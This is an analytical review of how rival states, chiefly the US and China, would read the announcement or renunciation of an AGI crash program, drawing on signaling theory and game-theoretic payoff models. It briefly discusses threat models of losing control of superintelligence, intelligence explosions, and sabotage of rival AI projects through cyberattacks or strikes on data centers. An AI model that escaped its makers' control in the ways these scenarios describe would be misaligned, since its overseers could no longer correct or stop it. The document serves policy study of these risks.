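# How rival states read the announcement or renunciation of an AGI crash program

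## Crash programs, renunciations and what a rival must infer from them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks. Since 2024 some Americans have urged their government to build it through a crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bomb. Others want states to renounce such programs publicly. If Washington announced or renounced a crash program, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to speed up China's own work, spy more, prepare to sabotage the American project, offer talks, or wait. The threat of such sabotage is central to a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Officials in Washington would face the same decisions if the declaration came from Beijing.

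Most definitions of AGI, according to the editors' introduction to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. The difference matters to a rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a country might profit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which leaves others time to catch up. Superintelligence might give its first owner a decisive military advantage if it arrived in a sudden jump and could undo an enemy's nuclear deterrent.

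A crash program is a state-directed, heavily funded effort to reach a technology as fast as possible, usually before a rival. The term excludes companies racing for profit and large research budgets with no defined end goal.

### Four statements that readers confuse

A call by advisers or commentators does not commit a government to anything. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI program. The recommendation did not fund a program or direct any agency to start one. But the news site The Decoder ran the headline *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, and a foreign reader who read only that would have mistaken the commission's advice for policy.

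A government leader who announces a program can sign orders and ask for funds, but the program may not be an AGI crash program. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. Officials compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, and the Chinese business site Huxiu called it the Manhattan Project of the AI era in the headline of *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026).

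A state that renounces a crash program may publicly promise not to run one at all, or only not to run one in secret, which leaves it free to run one openly. A rival that believes the first promise has less reason to race, while one that believes the second may still have a program to fear but knows where to look for it. Both promises are hard to verify because nobody can easily prove the absence of a hidden project. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think that ruling out unknown, highly capable American systems might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware inside the United States.

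Under their own proposal, which they call restraint, the United States might still acquire very powerful AI but would commit not to use it to threaten the survival of other states.

### The security dilemma and the trust dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so that the other responds in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts it with ordinary home security, where bars on the windows protect a family and alarm only criminals. States seldom have such purely defensive options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same ships could raid the coast or cut the trade of any other maritime country. A closer household parallel is a man who buys a rifle after a break-in. The neighbor he has been quarreling with is now less safe and may buy one too, though neither wants to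 shoot anybody.

A trust dilemma is narrower. Each state prefers mutual restraint to racing, but races if it expects the other to race. Jervis takes his example from Rousseau: a party of hunters will all eat well if everyone helps to trap the stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit the rest get nothing. A hunter who doubts his companions therefore goes for a rabbit himself, even though he would rather have venison. (In the better-known prisoner's dilemma each side does best by racing while the other holds back, so in a single round even perfect trust would not stop it.)

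Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11 percent, so on these numbers a renunciation would not have to be very convincing to work.

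That result depends heavily on scoring being left behind at zero. If a government thinks being left behind would end its independence and scores it at −50, the threshold rises to about 86 percent, and a doubtful promise is no longer enough. Katzke and Futerman respond that a race is itself a disaster, since it may bring war or an AI that nobody controls. If the government scores a mutual race at −49, the threshold falls back to 11 percent. The threshold therefore depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race, and people who agree on everything else can disagree about that.

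Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

### Cheap talk and costly signals

How far a declaration moves *p* depends partly on how much a state must sacrifice to make it. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice and that an insincere state could make as easily as a sincere one. A used-car seller's claim that the engine is sound is cheap talk, because the seller of a bad car would say it too. A costly signal is a statement or act that would require too great a sacrifice for an insincere state to imitate. A two-year warranty is a costly signal, because honoring it would bankrupt the seller of a bad car.

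Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, so that they will suffer later, especially with their own public, if they do not follow through, as a seller does by offering a warranty. Or they can sink costs by paying up front, whatever happens next, as a government does when it mobilizes troops or a house buyer does by paying for a survey before making an offer.

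A public promise to forgo a crash program constrains a leader somewhat, but Katzke and Futerman consider public statements a relatively weak commitment device. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change the incentives of a state that believes its survival is at stake.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a crisis in which a threatened state can find allies, build arms or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. In that model, even cheap talk can change beliefs about an adversary's intentions, and one explanation is that hostile words risk provoking those reactions. A rival may therefore reasonably find the announcement of a crash program more believable than a renunciation, because announcing one invites countermeasures, while renouncing one invites relief, which a state with a hidden program would want.

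### What the rival has to work out

The official reading the declaration needs answers to four questions, and the text of the declaration settles none of them.

1. **Intent.** The same program could serve to keep a rival from dominating or to dominate it. Speeches and essays are evidence, including those by people outside government. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and they think such language gives Beijing and Moscow clear reason to worry.

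2. **Capability.** This means whether the state has the chips, data centers and researchers, and also whether AGI would deliver what the rival fears. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that this may not help, because leaders act on what they believe: fear that a rival is about to manage a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if the strike is a fantasy.

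3. **Progress.** Here everything turns on observability, that is, how well a rival can see that a project exists, where it is and how far it has got. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites and similar means to find the enormous data centers that a superintelligence project would need. A satellite picture of a building, though, says little about how good the model inside it is. Sarah Kreps considers a long stretch of such guessing, before AGI arrives, more dangerous than the arrival.

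4. **Whether the speaker can bind the state.** Jervis observes that leaders cannot commit their successors, or even their own later selves. Patell and Guest add that the prospect of overwhelming power may itself change what a government wants. Private companies complicate this further, since in the United States it is companies that seem most able and most eager to build such systems. A presidential promise that left them free might look empty from Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers read AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go: they treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

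A government that mistakes a cautious rival for an aggressive one enters an unnecessary arms race. If it instead underestimates a rival's aggression, it may find out too late, as Britain and France did with Germany in the 1930s.

### What has been said, 2024 to late 2026

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* for an American-led drive to superintelligence.
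- October 2024: Amodei calls for a coalition of democracies to secure military superiority through AI.
- November 2024: the congressional commission recommends its AGI program.
- November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission.
- September 26, 2026: the two governments have agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, as Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026); the deal includes an incident channel, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.
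- September 29, 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and gives regulators 60 days to define it, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.
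- October 2026: China's leadership issues guidelines that call for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI and for faster breakthroughs in strategic technologies, as the American state broadcaster VOA reports.
- Mid-November 2026: US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two sides plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.
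- November 19, 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen and agree, on Bessent's account, that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI.
- The same week: Trump, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, as reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
- After November 22, 2026: Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, calls for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

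The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a boast in the later entries of leading the world in it does not necessarily refer to a project to surpass human ability. A translator in Beijing, or an analyst who already suspected such a project, could easily miss this.

As of late November 2026, no state appears to have formally forsworn an AGI crash program or promised not to run one in secret. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have announced one under that name. Ansari's appeal is one legislator's call and commits nobody. The Shenzhen understanding is the closest the two leaders have come to a shared limit, but it concerns who makes military decisions and does not restrict what either country builds. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained it, and the two capitals described it differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control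 AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke of keeping AI from acting autonomously in major military actions, while the Chinese news agency Xinhua had Xi proposing that the two countries work together to keep AI "under human control". The planned exchange of testing practices and the incident channel come closest to addressing secrecy. A rival would learn from them how the other side checks its models and when something has gone badly wrong, but neither would oblige a government to disclose that a program exists.

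## The view that announcing a crash program provokes rivals

On one view, announcing an AGI crash program would immediately make the United States less safe. If Chinese leaders believed that AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, could settle the contest between the two countries for good, they would take the announcement as evidence that Washington meant to dominate them. Rather than wait for that to happen, they could speed up their own work, steal the American results or attack the project. The United States would then lose some or all of the advantage it had hoped for, and an attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

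People can oppose a crash program without accepting the provocation argument. When the congressional commission recommended one, Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called it a "suicide race" because nobody knows how to control the system it would produce. His objection would stand even if no foreign government noticed the program, whereas the provocation argument depends on what foreign governments believe and what they can do about it.

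### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman make the fullest case for this view in *The Manhattan Trap*. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by people who want to race, that superintelligence will be decisive and that governments are rational and understand the stakes. They conclude that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If an American project could overwhelm China's military, China would have a strong reason to stop it. If the advantage were small or slow to arrive, China would have less to fear, but the United States would also have less reason to hurry.

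Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, describe Chinese planners as facing a choice between permanent subordination and military action before the US project succeeds. Chinese leaders might hope to keep a war with a nuclear power small by using cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centers and chip plants. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would not rule these out. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the players who fell behind regularly went to war. This is weak evidence, because players in a game do not suffer the losses of a real war.

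China could also try to steal the technology. Soviet spies obtained key information from the original Manhattan Project, and a modern spy could copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. The United States could cut the project's computers off from outside networks and watch its staff closely. But these measures might drive away the best researchers, and they would probably concentrate the work in one place, where a single strike could destroy it. Washington would therefore face a dilemma, because successful spying would let China keep up cheaply, while failed spying would give it a stronger reason to attack.

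Katzke and Futerman consider three ways an American project might avoid provoking China. China might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no rival to beat. The United States might hide its progress, though they think its power use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it. Or China might be confident enough of winning to leave the American project alone, but that would require a very close race, with no spare time to make the technology safe.

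*The Manhattan Trap* too quickly dismisses the possibility that a government might hurry even when no rival is racing it, in order to finish before one starts. But such a government would be foolish to alert its rival by announcing the program. The paper's argument is therefore stronger against a declared program than against a secret one, if a secret one is possible at all.

The trap has two further parts. First, a system that could defeat a foreign superpower could also defeat the country that built it if its makers lost control. The very fast improvement needed for a decisive lead would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Second, if they did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress, the courts and the army.

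Fear of a rival can lead a government to accept these risks. Katzke and Futerman imagine American officials on the brink of building superintelligence who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. The officials also see a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, an outcome they consider just as bad, so they go ahead. If they had put the chance of China building it at 5 percent, they would have stopped. A Chinese announcement that raised their estimate from 5 to 20 percent could therefore lead them to accept a 10 percent risk of losing control that they would otherwise have refused.

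### Three other forecasts of Beijing's response

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* about what they call the monopoly strategy. They picture the government using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert. Top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals, would work there toward the stated goal of a strategic monopoly, meaning power so complete that even nuclear weapons could not check it. Satellites would easily find the compound, and an enemy could strike it first. The three write that the plan assumes rivals would accept lasting inferiority or the risk of human extinction "rather than move to prevent it."

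China would have cause for alarm whether the United States kept control of its superintelligence or lost it. An assurance of peaceful intentions would address only the first danger, so even a Chinese leader who trusted Washington completely could want to stop a project that Washington might lose control of.

A diagram in the same work maps possible outcomes of an American superintelligence project. Along one path, the project outpaces China, escapes sabotage and keeps control while AI systems take over designing their successors, but it does not produce superintelligence or a decisive weapon. Global power barely shifts, yet Beijing condemns the bid for monopoly as a severe escalation, so the United States has provoked China for almost no gain. Hendrycks and colleagues call extreme escalation the typical outcome and human extinction the worst foreseeable one. "Typical" is their judgment, since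 nobody has run such a project. Their precedents are also mixed. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not do it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the danger of escalation that states should rely on threatened sabotage, as MAIM proposes.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect an official "US National Project" to alarm other countries. Foreigners might see it as a Manhattan Project for AI, and its leaders might call it that. China could then enter the arms race or threaten sabotage. Their examples of failure also include a Russian threat of nuclear war if the United States attempts an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems.

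Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under a national project and medium if private companies carry on with little government involvement. The difference is their rough estimate of how much a government program adds to the risk. It covers the whole program, including any attempt to control AI development abroad, so it doesn't isolate the effect of announcing it. They want an international halt to dangerous AI development, under which they rate the risk of war as low.

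Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the argument more cautiously in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). Their three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the technology. They point out that governments can count missiles and planes but cannot easily measure AI capability, so two rivals may disagree about who is ahead, and each might enter a war expecting to win. A secret cyberattack could make the mistake worse if it had already disabled some of one side's weapons without that side knowing.

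### When an announcement changes the best choice

In a trust dilemma, an announcement can start a race even if it does not make anyone more ambitious. Suppose Beijing scores the outcomes 4 if both countries hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone, so it would rather have mutual restraint than a lead.

Let *p* be Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington will hold back. If Beijing holds back, it gets 4 if Washington also holds back and nothing otherwise, so holding back is worth 4*p* on average. If Beijing races, it gets 3 if Washington holds back and 2 otherwise, so racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above two thirds.

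| Chance that Washington holds back | Value to Beijing of holding back | Value to Beijing of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.75 | Hold back |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Race |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | Race |

An announcement that cut the estimate from 0.75 to 0.5 would therefore move China from preferring restraint to racing. If the United States scores the outcomes the same way, it also gets 2 instead of a possible 4. Even racing alone would have given it only 3.

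The result depends on where trust starts and how far it falls. An equally large drop, from 0.95 to 0.7, changes nothing because it leaves Beijing above the threshold. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs put the threshold at about 0.11, so a drop from 0.75 to 0.5 would not matter either. With a threshold that low, a doubtful renunciation could work, but states could also tolerate a fair amount of loose talk about racing.

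If Beijing believes the announcement of a funded, official crash program, *p* falls close to zero, and racing is the better choice on either set of numbers. The calculation supports the warning about a firm presidential announcement much more strongly than the same warning about a commission's advice. It leaves out theft and attack, however, and treats each government as a single decision-maker with fixed scores.

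### How talk of a race can bring one about

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks talk of an AGI race could be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He calls the story a dangerous fiction, partly because it could come true. If American officials believe it, they will speed up, and Chinese officials who see this may decide they have to do the same, which would convince the Americans that they had been right all along.

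The worry predates the proposals for an AGI crash program. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites work by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave on the risks of both an AI race and the narrative of one. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, published in Palladium, Grace Werner writes that rhetoric meant to galvanize Western AI development creates a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition. Foreign officials can read such speeches even though the speakers may want only funding or lighter regulation.

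*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives an early example. In 2017, according to a report in the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. So officials do not always believe claims about a rival's crash program, even from the head of a leading AI company.

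That same year China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan contained nothing about sabotaging or disarming anyone, but a defense contractor and a Washington think tank soon described the contest as at least as important as the space race. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from roughly $800 million to $1.8 billion. The Chinese plan is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but American companies and officials cited the Chinese threat when they asked for money.

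Papers that warn about provocation, such as *The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, also spread the belief that would start a race, although they are meant to prevent one. A Chinese planner who did not think superintelligence could be decisive could learn from either paper that a rational government ought to fear it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument works only if China is not already racing. If it is, American talk of a race is accurate and can do much less to provoke one. The argument therefore depends heavily on what Chinese leaders believe.

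### Do leaders think AGI would be decisive?

The key phrase in Washington and Silicon Valley is "decisive strategic advantage." A commentary on the website of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a technological lead large enough for "complete world domination." The commentary casts doubt on whether anyone could get such a lead.

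American administrations have not taken a consistent view of AGI. Senior officials under Biden came to think it might arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance, according to Transformer, and this belief helped motivate their limits on chip sales to China. Trump's officials are more divided. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, has dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong."

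Chinese plans show little sign of the belief. China's main blueprint for applying AI across the economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its current five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The chief economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. The two writers saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

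Public plans are poor evidence about secret ones, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Beijing's handling of computing power is better evidence. A serious state project would have to bring a great deal of it together, and Transformer reported in May 2026 that the government had made no concerted move to do so. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that an AGI race is under way. A year later, they and Rendall still found that China was not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public.

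If China's leaders think of AI as something like electricity, they might see an American crash program as a very expensive industrial policy. They could respond by putting more AI into Chinese factories, which would threaten nobody's survival. The provocation argument is weakest here as an account of how Beijing would react today.

Proponents reply, with good reason, that an announcement might change what rivals believe. Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan and Apollo programs each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. If Washington committed money on that scale to AGI, a doubtful official in Beijing could reasonably wonder what the Americans knew. Rendall and colleagues think that, whatever China believes now, it may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Karl Mueller's warning about disarming strikes, that the fear need not be correct to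 have an effect, applies here too.

Katzke and Futerman can also say that they are answering people who already consider superintelligence decisive. An American who wants a crash program for that reason cannot safely assume that Chinese leaders will continue to doubt this. Katzke and Futerman's argument is much weaker against a president who announces a program to cure diseases or raise productivity, if Chinese leaders believe him.

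### Would Beijing see a bid for dominance?

American officials have often called AI development a race. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's recollection of one remark, but it suggests that an announcement could do harm by weakening the people around China's leaders who favor restraint, even if it persuaded the leaders of nothing new.

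An American reader can also take a proposal to be more aggressive than it was. The congressional commission recommended a program to acquire AGI, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a Manhattan Project for superintelligence and associate with a bid for a global monopoly. If they can read a proposal in their own language this way, an intelligence analyst in Beijing is likely to do so too. That analyst would also find that Alexandr Wang, who helped write their warning, had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January of the same year telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

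But "dominance" can mean market share. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes the action plan as depicting a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." That would hurt Chinese companies, but it would not disarm the Chinese military. The administration has also repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, which Rendall and colleagues see as a sign that it has not consistently tried to race. A state bent on permanent supremacy would be unlikely to sell its rival advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's H200. China's leaders could reasonably conclude that Washington is more interested in profiting from China than in ruling it. A crash program accompanied by a ban on chip sales would be much harder to interpret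 as commercial.

### Could China race, steal or attack?

China would struggle to race the way the United States does, because it has fewer advanced chips and its companies have less money. Zhipu AI, one of its leading developers, had raised around $2 billion by May 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A Chinese crash program could concentrate chips and talent now spread across many companies, but China would still start behind the United States.

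This also carries risks for the United States. Katzke and Futerman observe that states sometimes go to war because they cannot keep pace with an enemy's arms. The less hope China had of catching up on its own, the more it would have to rely on spies or saboteurs. Spying would be cheaper and less likely to lead to war.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would readily attack a rival's AGI program. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a program, and bombing data centers would mean going to war with a nuclear power over what would look like harmless office work. But they also note that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think leaders might take such a risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if they could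 see that an intelligence explosion had begun. A race would also raise tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose disputed status could already lead to war.

If they are right, the risk of an attack would be greatest late in a project, when a rival could see results, and much lower on the day of the announcement. A rival would more likely respond at first by spending more money and using more spies. Beijing could probably learn of the project from satellites even without a presidential speech. The speech would still matter, because Beijing would learn from it what the new data centers were for, and because a president who has promised in public to win would find it hard to stop.

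## The view that announcing a crash program does little harm, or helps

People who want an American crash program write a great deal about China's abilities but little about how Beijing would interpret the announcement. Three independent claims support their position. The first is that China is already racing, so an American announcement will not change its course. The second is that Chinese officials judge the United States by its chips and spending and learn little from its speeches. The third and most ambitious is that a declared program would show American resolve and might persuade China not to compete.

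### What advocates have proposed

The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability." All 12 commissioners voted for the report. (The next item on their list of priorities would end duty-free entry for online purchases worth less than $800.)

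The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to fund them. It also asked for the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", which would require suppliers, such as makers of chips or electrical transformers, to fill the government's orders before those of private customers. The government still could not simply seize the suppliers' property.

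The commission did not say who would run the program, whether companies would have to merge or whether foreign researchers could take part. The goal was also unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people, then added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The trade publication MeriTalk misquoted the last phrase, replacing "surpass" with "usurp", which could sound more threatening when translated into Chinese.

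Two commissioners later explained their reasoning in an interview with Axios. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, said the United States had to be the "first mover" and would get there through contracts with AI companies. He said the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the space race had all worked that way. So he meant the comparison with the atomic bomb at least partly as a point about procurement, which nobody in Beijing could have guessed from the recommendation. Asked about losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, worried more about complacency while China surged ahead. Neither discussed how China might respond to the program.

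Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a longer case five months before the commission reported. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he mainly predicts that the government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone likes it. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the Pentagon somewhat as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

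He also thinks a government project would be better than leaving superintelligence to startups. He argues that startups cannot keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. A government project with a clear lead could slow down when a system looked unsafe, whereas competing companies might not. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If the forecast is wrong, Washington could provoke China over a technology that is still far away.

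### If China would race anyway

Changing one of the payoffs used earlier expresses the claim that words change nothing. Racing alone is now worth 5 to Beijing instead of 3, because Beijing would rather have AGI to itself than see both countries go without. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0.

Let *p* again be Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington holds back. Holding back is still worth 4*p* to Beijing. Racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Racing is better by 2 − *p*, which is at least 1 whatever *p* is. If Beijing is certain that Washington will hold back, it gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If it is certain that Washington will race, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back.

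This is a prisoner's dilemma. An announcement that cut *p* from 0.75 to 0.5 would not affect Beijing's choice, and neither would the most convincing renunciation. But the calculation allows Beijing only two choices, and a government already racing could still respond to an American announcement by racing harder or preparing an attack.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organization, examine when this situation arises. In their model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. Countries moving at the same pace have an equal chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's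 chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. The two countries agree on these values.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average, before subtracting the cost *c*. If that gain is larger than *c*, each country does best to accelerate whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is smaller than *c*, mutual restraint is also stable.

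For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table gives one country's average payoff at two levels of risk.

| What the countries do | Payoff if *c* is 10 | Payoff if *c* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates and the other does not | 66 | 56 |
| The other accelerates and it does not | 34 | 24 |
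| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

At the lower cost, accelerating is always better. At the higher cost, a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too, since that yields 60 rather than 56, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate should also accelerate. Holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival holds back is greater than the gain divided by *c*, which here is 16/20, or 80 percent. An announcement that lowered trust from 90 to 50 percent would therefore start a race at the higher cost but make no difference at the lower one.

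So advocates who say that announcing is harmless are making a claim about how Chinese leaders weigh the danger of rushing AI development against the benefits of being first. The RAND model does not settle whether that claim is correct, and it does not include government announcements.

Cooperation can survive in a longer race even when it would fail in a single round. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let *r* be the chance that a round passes without AGI. If the two countries must choose one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is stable when

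(1 − *r*)/*r* × (gain − *c*) < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is what each earns per round if both keep to the baseline, and *F* is what a country earns if it accelerates alone. With a gain of 16 and a cost of 10, a 90 percent chance that AGI does not arrive means that *C* needs to exceed *F* by only about 0.7. If the chance is 50 percent, *C* has to be larger by 6. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems to come closer, and an American crash program would suggest to China that it was close.

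Two countries could also agree to hold back, each threatening to race forever if the other accelerates. That threat can work only if both care enough about later rounds and can detect a breach. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will favor acceleration until both governments believe the risks outweigh the prize and can check each other's conduct. They acknowledge that real governments may disagree about the risks, and that following might sometimes be better than leading.

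### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's report on the day it came out, and wrote *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. One chapter compares the two countries' emerging technologies, including AI, but doesn't make the case for a crash program. The recommendation looks like a late addition, and may have been meant to test Washington's reaction.

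Lovely also found mistakes that a specialist would have caught, such as references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3". He compared China's 2017 AI plan with market forecasts. The plan's target for 2030 was an industry worth one trillion yuan, which he put at about $190 billion. Forecasters already expected China's AI market to reach $155 billion by then, and the American one $224 billion. The target looked to him like ordinary industrial ambition. He argued that the commission had given no reason to think China was racing, though he did not claim to know that it wasn't.

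In the commission's defense, a plan from 2017 is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. The commission also received classified briefings and put some of what it learned in a classified annex, so its best evidence might be secret. But Kuiken did not appeal to secret evidence when he explained his reasoning to Axios. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. Planners sometimes have to work this way, but a Chinese official who adopted the same rule would start a crash program on suspicion alone.

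Aschenbrenner does not claim that China is already racing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of his book, he writes that China has a clear path to being competitive "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", meaning the Chinese Communist Party. This weakens the view that an announcement would be harmless, because the announcement might be what alerts the Party. He expects the Party to have noticed by the time a government project begins. But he also wants the project to begin a couple of years early so that officials can prepare, and the earlier Washington announces it, the more likely China is to learn something new.

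In a comment that Lovely reprinted in full, the pseudonymous writer Gwern relayed what Steve Hsu, whom Gwern calls a long-time China hawk, had heard from investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he met were quietly confident that China could let the Americans spend the money, then copy whatever worked and make it more cheaply. By his account, nobody would spend a billion dollars on training one model without clear backing from the top. This account is secondhand and from 2024, but it fits later signs that Beijing treated AI mainly as an economic technology.

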